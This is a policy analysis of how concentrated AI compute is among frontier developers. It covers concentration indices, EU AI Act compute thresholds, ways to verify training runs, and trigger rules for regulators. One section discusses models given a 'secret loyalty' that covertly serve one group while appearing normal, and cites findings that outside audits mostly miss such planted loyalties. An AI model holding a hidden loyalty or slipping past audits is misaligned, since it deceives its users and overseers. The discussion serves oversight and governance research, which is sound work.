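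Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute in December 2025. DeepMind has no outside compute provider whose accounts might narrow that interval. If the other four frontier developers are at their median estimates, DeepMind has between 18% and 36% of the five developers' combined compute, which would rank it third at the low end and first at the high end.

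The concentration index barely reflects the uncertainty about DeepMind's share. The index is 2,219 at both the bottom of DeepMind's interval and the median, because the other developers' shares rise as DeepMind's falls. A large error in the estimate for one developer can therefore leave the index unchanged.

These estimates were also more than eight months old when Epoch AI published them on 9 September 2026. If the world's stock of AI compute is growing 2.7-fold a year, it roughly doubled in that time.

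### Training runs

A developer has detailed records of its training runs but rarely publishes them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes new reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others. At the time, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but outside experts wrote it and it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

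Reliable public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 still appear to be scarce. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to chart the largest estimated training runs up to August 2026, and warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change.

Partial disclosures allow a wide range of estimates of training compute. OpenAI's largest run reportedly used more than 100,000 chips. If it used exactly 100,000 chips as fast as an H100 (about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak) and ran them at 40% of peak for two months, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the chips were 2.3 times as fast and the run lasted six months, the total would be nearly 3 × 10²⁷, about seven times as much.

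### What reporting duties would add

The European Union's AI Act would give at least regulators figures in place of some of these guesses. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model will exceed a compute threshold, currently 10²⁵ operations. Developers of general-purpose models also have to document their training compute, training time and energy consumption, and give authorities the relevant information on request.

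The law does not specify when a developer "knows" how large a run will be. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers have a rough idea of the available compute 3 to 12 months before training and a reliable estimate in the last two weeks, when they commit the chips. They recommend notification during those two weeks. A full run typically takes two to six months, so a report at the end would come too late for any preventive action.

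These reports have limits as data for a concentration index. They go to the authorities rather than the public. They cover individual models, so they wouldn't show how much compute Google DeepMind uses in total. They may also count compute that public estimates leave out. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large and varied dataset. The Act also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

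President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have covered hardware as well. It called for companies to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. It also called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a scheme for identifying customers, the US government cannot know how China uses compute.

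Some proposals would have chips report their location, which would help track chips that disappear after a sale. Epoch AI cites reporting that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the cloud company's sites. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Regular location reports could resolve many such cases and make estimates less dependent on an assumed detection rate. They would not show who was renting a chip or what it was computing.

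### Verifying declared and undeclared runs

For a declared run, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two calculations of the compute. The hardware calculation multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. Suppose a developer reports that 20,000 H100s ran at 30% of their peak for 35 days, or 3.02 million seconds:

20,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 × (3.02 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

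The other calculation starts from the model. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter, one of the numbers that training adjusts, for every token, or fragment of text. If the developer reports 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The two reports agree. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small mismatch proves little, but a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of a false report. A regulator could make another estimate from the electricity the run used. All these figures would still come from the developer, so they could be consistent with each other and still be false.

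A cloud company can provide more independent evidence. It already records how many chips a customer had and for how long, for billing and monitoring. These records set an upper limit on the customer's training compute at that company, because some of the chips may have done other work. The evidence is less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as with Google. Access is also a problem for European regulators, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

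A regulator looking for undeclared training runs has to start with the organisations that could have carried one out. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers and keeping a map of large clusters, which could combine company statements with chip sellers' reports of large transactions. Satellite images and energy monitoring could fill gaps, but Erben and colleagues consider such monitoring intrusive and would mostly reserve it for high-risk suspects. The task is manageable now because few organisations have enough hardware for the largest runs.

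A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test results. This is less precise, because methods keep improving. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research suggesting that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. A model whose methods were nine months ahead of the rest would therefore appear to have used twice its actual compute. The approach also requires access to the model, so it can't detect a model that a developer keeps private.

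The most ambitious proposal combines chips that log their own activity for inspectors to check with monitoring of the chip supply chain. Erben and colleagues think this could be highly effective for both declared and undeclared runs. But the technology was not available when they wrote, and implementing the proposal fully would require governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world to cooperate.

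### How far hidden capacity could move the index

Even without perfect data, it is possible to calculate how much unseen compute could change a concentration index. Let H be the observed index, s the leader's observed share in per cent, and u the fraction of the true total that nobody has seen. Adding the hidden part to the total multiplies every observed share by 1 − u, so the observed participants contribute (1 − u)²H. The true index is then

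- (1 − u)²H if very many tiny holders share the hidden part;
- (1 − u)²H + (100u)² if one new actor holds it;
- (1 − u)²H + (100u)² + 2(1 − u)s × 100u if the leader holds it.

The last term is the same 2ab that a merger adds. The index is highest when all the compute being divided goes to the largest holder, because a given amount raises the index most there, and lowest when that compute is completely dispersed.

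For the five frontier developers, H is 2,219 and s is 28.45. These are the results for different amounts of hidden compute:

| Share of the true total unseen | Dispersed | One new actor | The leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,003 | 2,028 | 2,298 |
| 10% | 1,797 | 1,897 | 2,410 |
| 25% | 1,248 | 1,873 | 2,940 |
| 50% | 555 | 3,055 | 4,477 |

With 10% of compute unseen, the true index could be on either side of the American line of 1,800. If a single new actor held all the unseen compute, the index would stay above that line whatever the actor's share. It would fall to about 1,816 when the actor had 18% of the total, then rise as its share grew further. Anyone who tries to measure concentration from located data centres alone misses roughly half of the compute, and the range is then so wide that the observed index is almost useless.

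Ten per cent is plausible. If Chinese developers used all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for frontier AI, these would make up 9.7% of a total that also included the five American developers' compute. The index would be about 1,900 if one developer had them all and about 1,810 if a great many developers shared them. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, since reports from the grey market describe many separate sales, often of a few dozen or a few hundred chips.

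### Control that leaves no trace in the shares

These bounds work only for compute missing from the count. A developer's chips count towards its share whether they serve the public or run a model that outsiders have never heard of. When Forethought examined the issue in April 2025, no rule required developers to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally, though some developers had made voluntary commitments. OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model the previous December and still hadn't released it.

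Outsiders sometimes get limited information about internal use. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This shows how heavily staff relied on AI, but not who could direct the most capable systems or for what purpose.

A secret loyalty is even harder to detect. A model with a secret loyalty has been trained to serve a particular person or group while appearing to work normally for everyone else. In tests on small open models, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside audits mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data found it. Forethought expects that auditors may also struggle because their AI systems are weaker than the developer's. But it notes that detection methods will improve too, and that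 auditors could test a model very thoroughly.

If one of the five frontier developers had a secretly loyal model, the developer's share of compute would be the same as before, and the index would still be 2,219. Lowering the threshold from 1,800 to 1,000 would put more developers under scrutiny, but it would be no better at picking out those with such a model. If 1% of developers had one, regardless of their share of compute, then on average 1% of the developers under scrutiny would have one at either threshold. Concentration could still matter indirectly, because if one developer were far ahead of all the others, nobody outside it might have the expertise to audit it.

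Audits and reports from staff would have to provide the evidence that market shares can't. In 2025 Forethought considered it very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so takes so much technical work. Erben and colleagues recommend secure, anonymous channels for staff who report breaches of the AI Act, and protection from retaliation for those who give their names. The EU's existing whistleblower directive applies to such reports, but it might not protect an employee who raises a concern about lawful conduct.

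Whistleblower protection matters most when few people know about a problem. If three employees know and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If protection raises each person's chance to 30%, the combined chance rises to 66%. With thirty employees, the combined chance would be 96% even at 10% each, though it could be lower in practice because colleagues may influence one another.

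Forethought worries more that AI systems will take over AI development, which could leave no employees who know what a model's training involved. Whistleblower protection would then achieve nothing. The remaining safeguard would be to have people the developer could not dismiss audit the training data and code as well as the finished model.

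## Setting thresholds

Several areas of law already attach consequences to a numerical threshold. The five in this table differ in what they count and in what happens to someone who crosses the threshold.

| Threshold | What it counts | Where the line is | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger presumption | Market shares after a merger | An HHI above 1,800 or a share above 30%, with a rise of more than 100 points | The agencies presume the merger unlawful unless the companies rebut this |
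| US merger notification | The value of a deal | $133.9 million | The companies notify the agencies and wait 30 days |
| US deposit cap | A bank's share of national deposits after an acquisition | 10% | Regulators must refuse most interstate acquisitions |
| EU AI Act | Operations used to train one model | 10²⁵ | The developer has extra safety duties |
| Nuclear safeguards | Kilograms of nuclear material | 8 kg for plutonium | Inspectors aim to notice the loss of that much within a set time |

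The notification rule covers far more deals than the agencies will ever challenge, because its purpose is to give them time to review deals. A deal worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million requires notification only if the companies are large enough, according to National Law Review's *FTC Announces New HSR Notification Thresholds for 2026* (2026). The FTC adjusts these amounts every year in line with gross national product (Mondaq, *FTC Announces Increased Reporting Thresholds For 2026*, 2026), so economic growth doesn't bring deals that are smaller relative to the economy under the rule.

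The deposit cap is blunter, because a bank can't escape it by showing that a particular deal would be harmless. Since 1994, federal law has barred regulators from approving most interstate acquisitions that would give a bank more than 10% of the country's deposits. That is far below the levels of concentration that usually worry antitrust agencies, since a market of ten banks with 10% each would have an HHI of only 1,000. But the cap applies only to acquisitions, so a bank can pass 10% by attracting more customers. The law also makes an exception for failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan Chase to take over First Republic Bank in 2023 when it already had more than 10%.

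Some thresholds define what is safe instead of what is dangerous. Under the European Commission's draft merger guidelines of 2026, a merged company with less than 25% of the market would be in a "safe harbour" whatever the HHI, according to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*. Suppose two companies have 38% of a market each and two others have 12% each. A merger of the smaller two would raise the HHI by 288 points to 3,464, so the American agencies would presume it unlawful, while the European draft would treat it as probably harmless. The Commission says its safe harbours are only indicative. It was about to adopt the final guidelines, according to The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*.

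The EU's threshold for AI models is based on training compute, not market share. Erben and colleagues explain that a developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model risky enough. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute thresholds this way, as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny and not as a final judgement on a model.

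Nuclear safeguards come closest to a threshold that depends on time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material to check that nobody is diverting it to weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" of each material, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, and sets a time within which inspectors should notice that this much is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
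|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

A country could turn plutonium metal into bomb components within days or weeks, but it would have to enrich low-enriched uranium further, which could take up to a year. The IAEA therefore allows more low-enriched uranium to go missing before it counts the loss as significant, and gives itself longer to detect the loss. These figures only determine how closely and how often inspectors have to look. Holding more than a significant quantity is not an offence, and many countries hold tonnes.

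### Shares and absolute amounts

The harm a supplier can do by refusing to sell depends on its share of the total supply, so a share threshold suits the power to withhold compute. An absolute threshold often suits the power to direct compute better, because a developer can do just as much with its chips after someone else buys more.

Fixed thresholds and percentage thresholds both go out of date as the world's stock of compute grows. At the end of 2025, 2 million H100-equivalents were 10% of the stock. If chip sales keep growing at the current rate, the same 2 million will be 3.8% at the end of 2026 and 1.5% a year later. A threshold fixed at 2 million would therefore catch more and more companies that had little power to withhold compute. A 10% threshold would let a company hold 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but 13.7 million two years later, enough to do things that nobody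 could do with 2 million.

Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the AI Act's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it twice a year. On Epoch AI's median projection, even the higher threshold would soon cover more than 20 models. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as plausible extremes, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

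They also suggest tying the threshold to the size of the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of it. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's projection assumes, a fixed threshold that started at a tenth of its size would be 1/46 of its size after one year and about 1/210 after two. A moving threshold would keep the number of models above it manageable, but a model could drop below it while remaining just as dangerous. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, since developers can get the same capability from less compute. A regulator's limited staff and society's improved ability to defend itself are reasons to raise it.

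A policy on concentration probably needs one threshold for a developer's share of compute and another for the absolute amount. It could cover any developer with more than a quarter of frontier compute, and also any developer with enough compute to build and run a dangerous system, whatever its share. The share threshold would also need a minimum amount of compute. Otherwise it would cover a university that owned 60% of the AI chips in a small country, even if that was only a few hundred chips.

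The US government has already written share limits for compute, though for a different purpose. Under the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, large cloud companies that wanted a general authorisation to build data centres abroad would have had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and closely allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other country. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Each limit was a share of one company's compute, so the rule would have let a company own any fraction of the world's total. It would also have kept compute concentrated in a group of friendly countries.

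Belfield urged competition authorities to pay more attention to compute, partly because it is easier to measure and divide than data or talent. An authority could split a cloud company into two with similar numbers of data centres. But he did not say how large a company's share should be before an authority splits it.

### From a ceiling to a trigger

An authority that waits until a share reaches the ceiling will act too late, because the share can keep growing while the authority finds out and responds. Suppose the share doubles every T months, detection takes d months and the response takes r months. A share that starts at S will then reach S × 2^((d + r)/T) before the response takes effect. Setting this equal to the ceiling gives the highest safe starting point:

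trigger = ceiling × 2^(−(d + r)/T).

For example, the ceiling could be 50%, the point at which one developer has as much frontier compute as all the others combined. Someone more worried about a race among many developers might choose a higher ceiling. If the share doubles every year, a 50% ceiling gives a trigger of 42% for a total delay of 3 months and 25% for a delay of 12 months.

A twelve-month delay is plausible. Epoch AI published its estimates of the frontier developers' compute more than eight months after the date they described, so a four-month response would bring the total delay to at least a year. The response could easily take that long, since chips that a company had already bought would continue to arrive unless the authority could stop those deliveries too. If developers reported their compute promptly and detection took one month instead of eight, the total delay would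 be five months and the trigger would rise to 37%. The authority could then leave more developers alone without raising the ceiling.

The authority should set a lower trigger when the estimate of a share is uncertain. If the true share may be 1.6 times the estimate, the authority has to divide the trigger by 1.6, which lowers it from 25% to about 16%. The top of Epoch AI's interval for Google DeepMind's compute is 1.6 times the central estimate. But if the reference total covers only the five frontier developers, more compute for DeepMind also raises the total, so its share rises by less than its compute does. The share would go from 26% to 36%, a factor of 1.4, and the trigger would be 18%.

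The doubling time matters as much as the delay. If a developer's compute grows h-fold a year while the total grows g-fold, its share doubles every

ln 2 / ln(h/g)

years. A developer that quadruples its compute while the total triples doubles its share in about 2.4 years. To double its share in one year while the total grew 2.7-fold, it would have to expand 5.4-fold. With a ceiling of 50%, the triggers are:

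| Total delay | Share doubles every 6 months | Share doubles every year | Share doubles every 2.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 42% | 47% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 25% | 37% |
| 24 months | 3% | 12.5% | 28% |

The developer's share could grow faster or slower than the steady doubling assumed here. A share can't keep doubling once it is large, because the developer's own purchases make up more and more of the total. A more realistic assumption may be that the ratio of the developer's compute to everyone else's doubles each year. This ratio is 1 to 1 at the 50% ceiling, so a year earlier it would have been 1 to 2, which is a 33% share. A 25% trigger would then be earlier than necessary.

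Any trigger based on gradual growth would come too late if a large amount of compute were transferred suddenly. Moving 300,000 H100-equivalents, the capacity of Colossus 1, from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would have raised Anthropic's share of the five developers' compute in December 2025 from 19% to 24%. Two developers with 25% each would reach the 50% ceiling on the day they merged. Mergers and very large transfers therefore need approval in advance.

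### When nobody can undo the control

The trigger falls quickly as the response gets slower. With a 50% ceiling and a share that doubles every year, a five-year response gives a trigger of 1.6%, and a ten-year response gives 0.05%. If nobody can ever undo the control, the response time is infinite and the trigger is zero. That threshold is unusable because it would apply to anyone with a single AI chip. The rule has to apply to the act of gaining control instead, before it happens.

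If a developer's share of compute is rising gradually and a regulator can stop further purchases, a trigger at 25% could prevent a monopoly that would be permanent once it existed. The trigger has to be low enough to leave time to halt the growth. A similar trigger would not work for copied model weights, because someone who copies them goes from having no control of the model to having full use of it in a single step, with no intermediate stage at which a regulator could intervene.

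Antitrust agencies already review large mergers before they close, for a related reason. Two companies that have combined their staff, computer systems and trade secrets are hard to separate again. A rule made in advance is also easier to justify when the damage would be permanent. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of abuse was enough to justify acting when nobody could correct the abuse, down from 33% when someone could.

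### Which rule for which form of control

Four kinds of rule are available. Monitoring requires companies to report regularly what they hold. A review lets an authority investigate and set conditions. A cap forbids anyone to go above a certain share. An advance prohibition forbids an action, either altogether or unless the authority has approved it. The table's assignments are proposals based on how easily others can see and undo each form of control.

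| Form of control | Kind of rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Monitor | The customer can usually find other chips in time, and both parties have records |
| Chip supply | Review | A second source takes years to build, but a cap would reduce the supply of chips |
| Owned compute | Review above a trigger | The share shrinks if the owner stops buying, and an authority can limit new purchases |
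| One developer's share of frontier compute | Review above a trigger, and a cap at the ceiling | A large lead may become self-reinforcing, and public estimates arrive late |
| Merger of frontier developers | Advance prohibition, unless approved | The share jumps in a day, and the companies are hard to separate afterwards |
| Sole access to a model's weights | Advance prohibition | Outsiders can't see it, and one person can use or copy the model before anyone responds |
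| Secret loyalty in a model | Advance prohibition, with audits during training | Outsiders may find out only when the model acts |

Monitoring is a sensible minimum for every row, because no trigger can be applied without data. A company can also fall under several rows at once, as Google would, and a rule that suits one of its activities may not suit the others.

The cap on frontier compute is the most debatable entry. If each developer is limited to c% of the compute, it takes at least 100/c developers to use all of it, so a 50% cap allows two equal developers but a 30% cap requires at least four. The 30% cap would rule out three equal developers, even though three might be safer than four if reckless competition is a greater danger than concentration.

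### Three test cases

Akimitsu reports that the leading supplier of AI chips has 86% of sales. That is far above a 50% ceiling, so the trigger formula is not needed. A 50% cap would be harmful if rivals could not expand quickly. For every 100 chips sold today, rivals sell 14, so the leader could also sell only 14, and total supply would fall by 72%. The regulator would then cause the kind of shortage it was trying to prevent. Splitting the company in two would be less damaging, but both halves would still need TSMC to make their chips.

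A better rule for this supplier would be to review how it allocates scarce chips, whether it refuses to serve competitors' customers, and what it acquires. Under the Department of Justice's guidelines, buying a rival with as little as 0.6% of the market would raise the index by more than 100 points and trigger the presumption of illegality.

An index of chip sales can miss the most important deals. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs, the worry was that Nvidia might restrict its competitors' access to those designs. Belfield recounts that the European Commission rejected Nvidia's promises to keep Arm neutral, that British and American authorities also opposed the deal, and that Nvidia abandoned it. Arm sold designs, not AI chips, so the purchase would hardly have changed the concentration of AI chip sales.

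European courts also let authorities consider evidence other than market share. In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the European Commission's ban on Booking's purchase of the flight seller eTraveli. Booking had 60–70% of the market for online hotel agencies, and eTraveli had no competing business in that market. According to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli* (2026), the court found material errors in the Commission's calculation of how much Booking's share would rise, but accepted the rest of its evidence that the deal would entrench Booking's dominance. Authorities reviewing a chip supplier could similarly rely on its contracts and internal documents when sales data are poor.

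A developer with 30% of frontier compute is harder to judge. OpenAI was close to that level in December 2025, with about 28% of the five developers' compute. Existing rules are unclear about a share of this size. The American presumption against mergers can apply just above 30%, while the EU's draft merger guidelines classify a share between 25% and 40% as "material", one step below "high", according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026).

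If the developer's share doubled every year, it would go from 30% to 50% in under nine months. An authority that relied on estimates more than eight months old would have almost no time to act. If the estimate of the developer's compute were also too low by a factor of 1.6, its true share would be about 41%, and it would reach the 50% ceiling in less than four months. But if its rivals were expanding just as fast, its share would stay at 30%. Since a 30% share alone would not justify a cap, the authority should find out how fast the share is growing before it restricts anything. That would mean requiring prompt reports from all frontier developers and advance approval of mergers and very large compute contracts.

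In the third case, one executive has sole access to a model's weights. No index based on the company's share of compute would reveal this. The executive can lock out everyone else and decide alone how to use the model. If the model is powerful enough to help him keep that control, others may be unable to respond.

The rule should therefore forbid the arrangement before the model exists. For example, a regulator could require that two people who don't report to each other approve every copy of the weights, and that no one person be able to revoke everyone else's access. It could check the access system before training starts and inspect the logs afterwards. An absolute threshold should determine which models the rule covers, because the danger comes from what the model can do, not from the developer's market share. The threshold can be fairly low because a second approval takes little effort.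 A threshold of 10²⁵ operations might cover too many models for detailed evaluations but still be reasonable for this rule.

### False alarms

Most holders that cross a trigger will probably be harmless. Whether this makes it a bad trigger depends on the response. Suppose 2% of the developers above a trigger would abuse their position and each do 200 units of harm. Then 98% of the alarms are false, and the average harm is 4 units per alarm. A review that prevented half the abuse would avert 2 units per alarm, so it would be worthwhile if its burden were equivalent to 0.5 units. A cap that prevented all the abuse would avert only 4 units, so it would not be worthwhile if its burden were equivalent to 10. An early trigger should therefore lead to a mild response, and stronger measures should require more evidence.

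The American merger thresholds limit the damage from false alarms in a similar way, because companies that cross them can still rebut the presumption and go ahead.

The number of alarms also depends on the kind of threshold. No more than three developers can each have more than 25% of frontier compute, so a small authority could investigate them all, whereas any number could exceed an absolute threshold. Erben and colleagues say the right level depends partly on how many models the enforcement authority can realistically evaluate. That workload is hard to predict, as Epoch AI's forecast ranges from 10 to 80 models by the start of 2027.

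An authority could reduce false alarms from bad estimates by counting significant competitors instead of calculating the HHI. The Department of Justice notes that the agencies may use such a count, which is most useful when shares are hard to measure or a wide gap separates the main competitors from smaller ones. Epoch AI's intervals leave the five frontier developers' shares very uncertain, but each developer almost certainly has a great deal of compute. A merger that reduced the five to four would therefore be obvious, whereas a 100-point rise in the HHI might be an estimation error. The count could not replace the share trigger, however, because it would not detect a leader increasing its lead over the others.

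### Splitting holdings to stay below the line

A company could try to avoid a threshold by dividing its compute among subsidiaries. If a company with a 40% share split its chips equally among four subsidiaries, and the authority counted each one separately, the company's contribution to the HHI would fall from 1,600 points to 400 and no subsidiary would reach a 25% trigger. The American notification rules already deal with the simplest version of this by treating a parent company and everything it controls as one "person", according to Mondaq. The value of a deal also includes any stake in the target that the buyer already has, according to National Law Review, so a company can't avoid notification by buying its target in small pieces.

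Compute would need wider rules than these, because a developer can control chips without owning them. Two formally independent companies might each own 20% of the compute and rent all of it to the same developer. An authority could track ownership and use separately, and apply a trigger to each. Colossus 1 would then count as xAI's by ownership and Anthropic's by use. The authority would also have to count options and exclusive contracts, or companies would use them instead of ordinary rentals. Deliberately hidden chips are a harder problem, because there may be enough of them to move the index across a threshold.

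Developers can also split a model's training into several runs. The AI Act counts the compute a developer uses across all stages of training, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing one run into two just below 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, set a separate threshold for further training of an existing model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains that further training with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a new regulated model, while less would have produced a "derivative" of the old one. This would have stopped developers from avoiding regulation by doing extensive training on top of an existing model, but they could still have kept that training just below the separate threshold.

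Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design training methods that comply with the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. They propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The Commission's power to classify models below the threshold also helps, because developers can't be sure of avoiding classification by staying just under it, though this leaves honest developers uncertain too.

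Penalties also have to suit the size of the companies. The maximum fine for failing to notify US regulators of a merger is $53,088 a day, or about $19 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A developer of that size might regard the fine as a minor cost, so a compute rule would need a penalty tied to revenue or a power to block the use of the chips.

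### Companies that grew by being better

A company may have a large share because its products are better or its costs are lower. Capping the share could then punish the company for its success and leave its customers worse off. A share can also rise without the company doing anything. If one of five equal developers went out of business and its compute were split equally among the other four, each remaining developer's share would rise from 20% to 25%.

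European law on dominant companies deals with this by considering their conduct as well as their size. In guidelines adopted on 3 September 2026, the Commission considers dominance "generally unlikely" below a 40% market share. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Article 102 Guidelines* (2026) explains that even above that level, the Commission normally asks whether the company has departed from competition on the merits and whether its conduct could exclude rivals. Simply having the best product would not be an abuse. The American deposit cap similarly leaves a bank free to attract depositors while restricting acquisitions.

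These approaches make sense for a chip supplier. Its customers benefit if it has earned its position, and the authority can concentrate on refusals to supply, exclusive contracts and acquisitions. According to The Business Times, the new European merger guidelines are meant to give companies more room to argue that consolidation brings investment, innovation and resilience. Under the draft, companies would still have to show that the benefits reached the customers whom the merger would otherwise harm.

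The objection is weaker when the concern is unchecked power. A developer that won 60% of frontier compute by making better models could do the same things with it as one that bought all its rivals, but a rule modelled on the deposit cap would stop only the developer that bought its rivals. There is also no obvious equivalent of showing that customers benefit, since cheap and useful models would not compensate people for losing their say in how a country is governed.

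Under a share cap, a developer already at the cap could grow as fast as total frontier compute, but no faster. If the total grew 2.7-fold in a year, the developer could also expand 2.7-fold. But a developer near the cap would have less reason to improve its models, because it could not buy the chips to serve the extra customers. An authority could reduce this disincentive by allowing the developer to exceed the cap if it accepted outside auditors, gave other parties access to its best models and let independent people stop its largest training runs.
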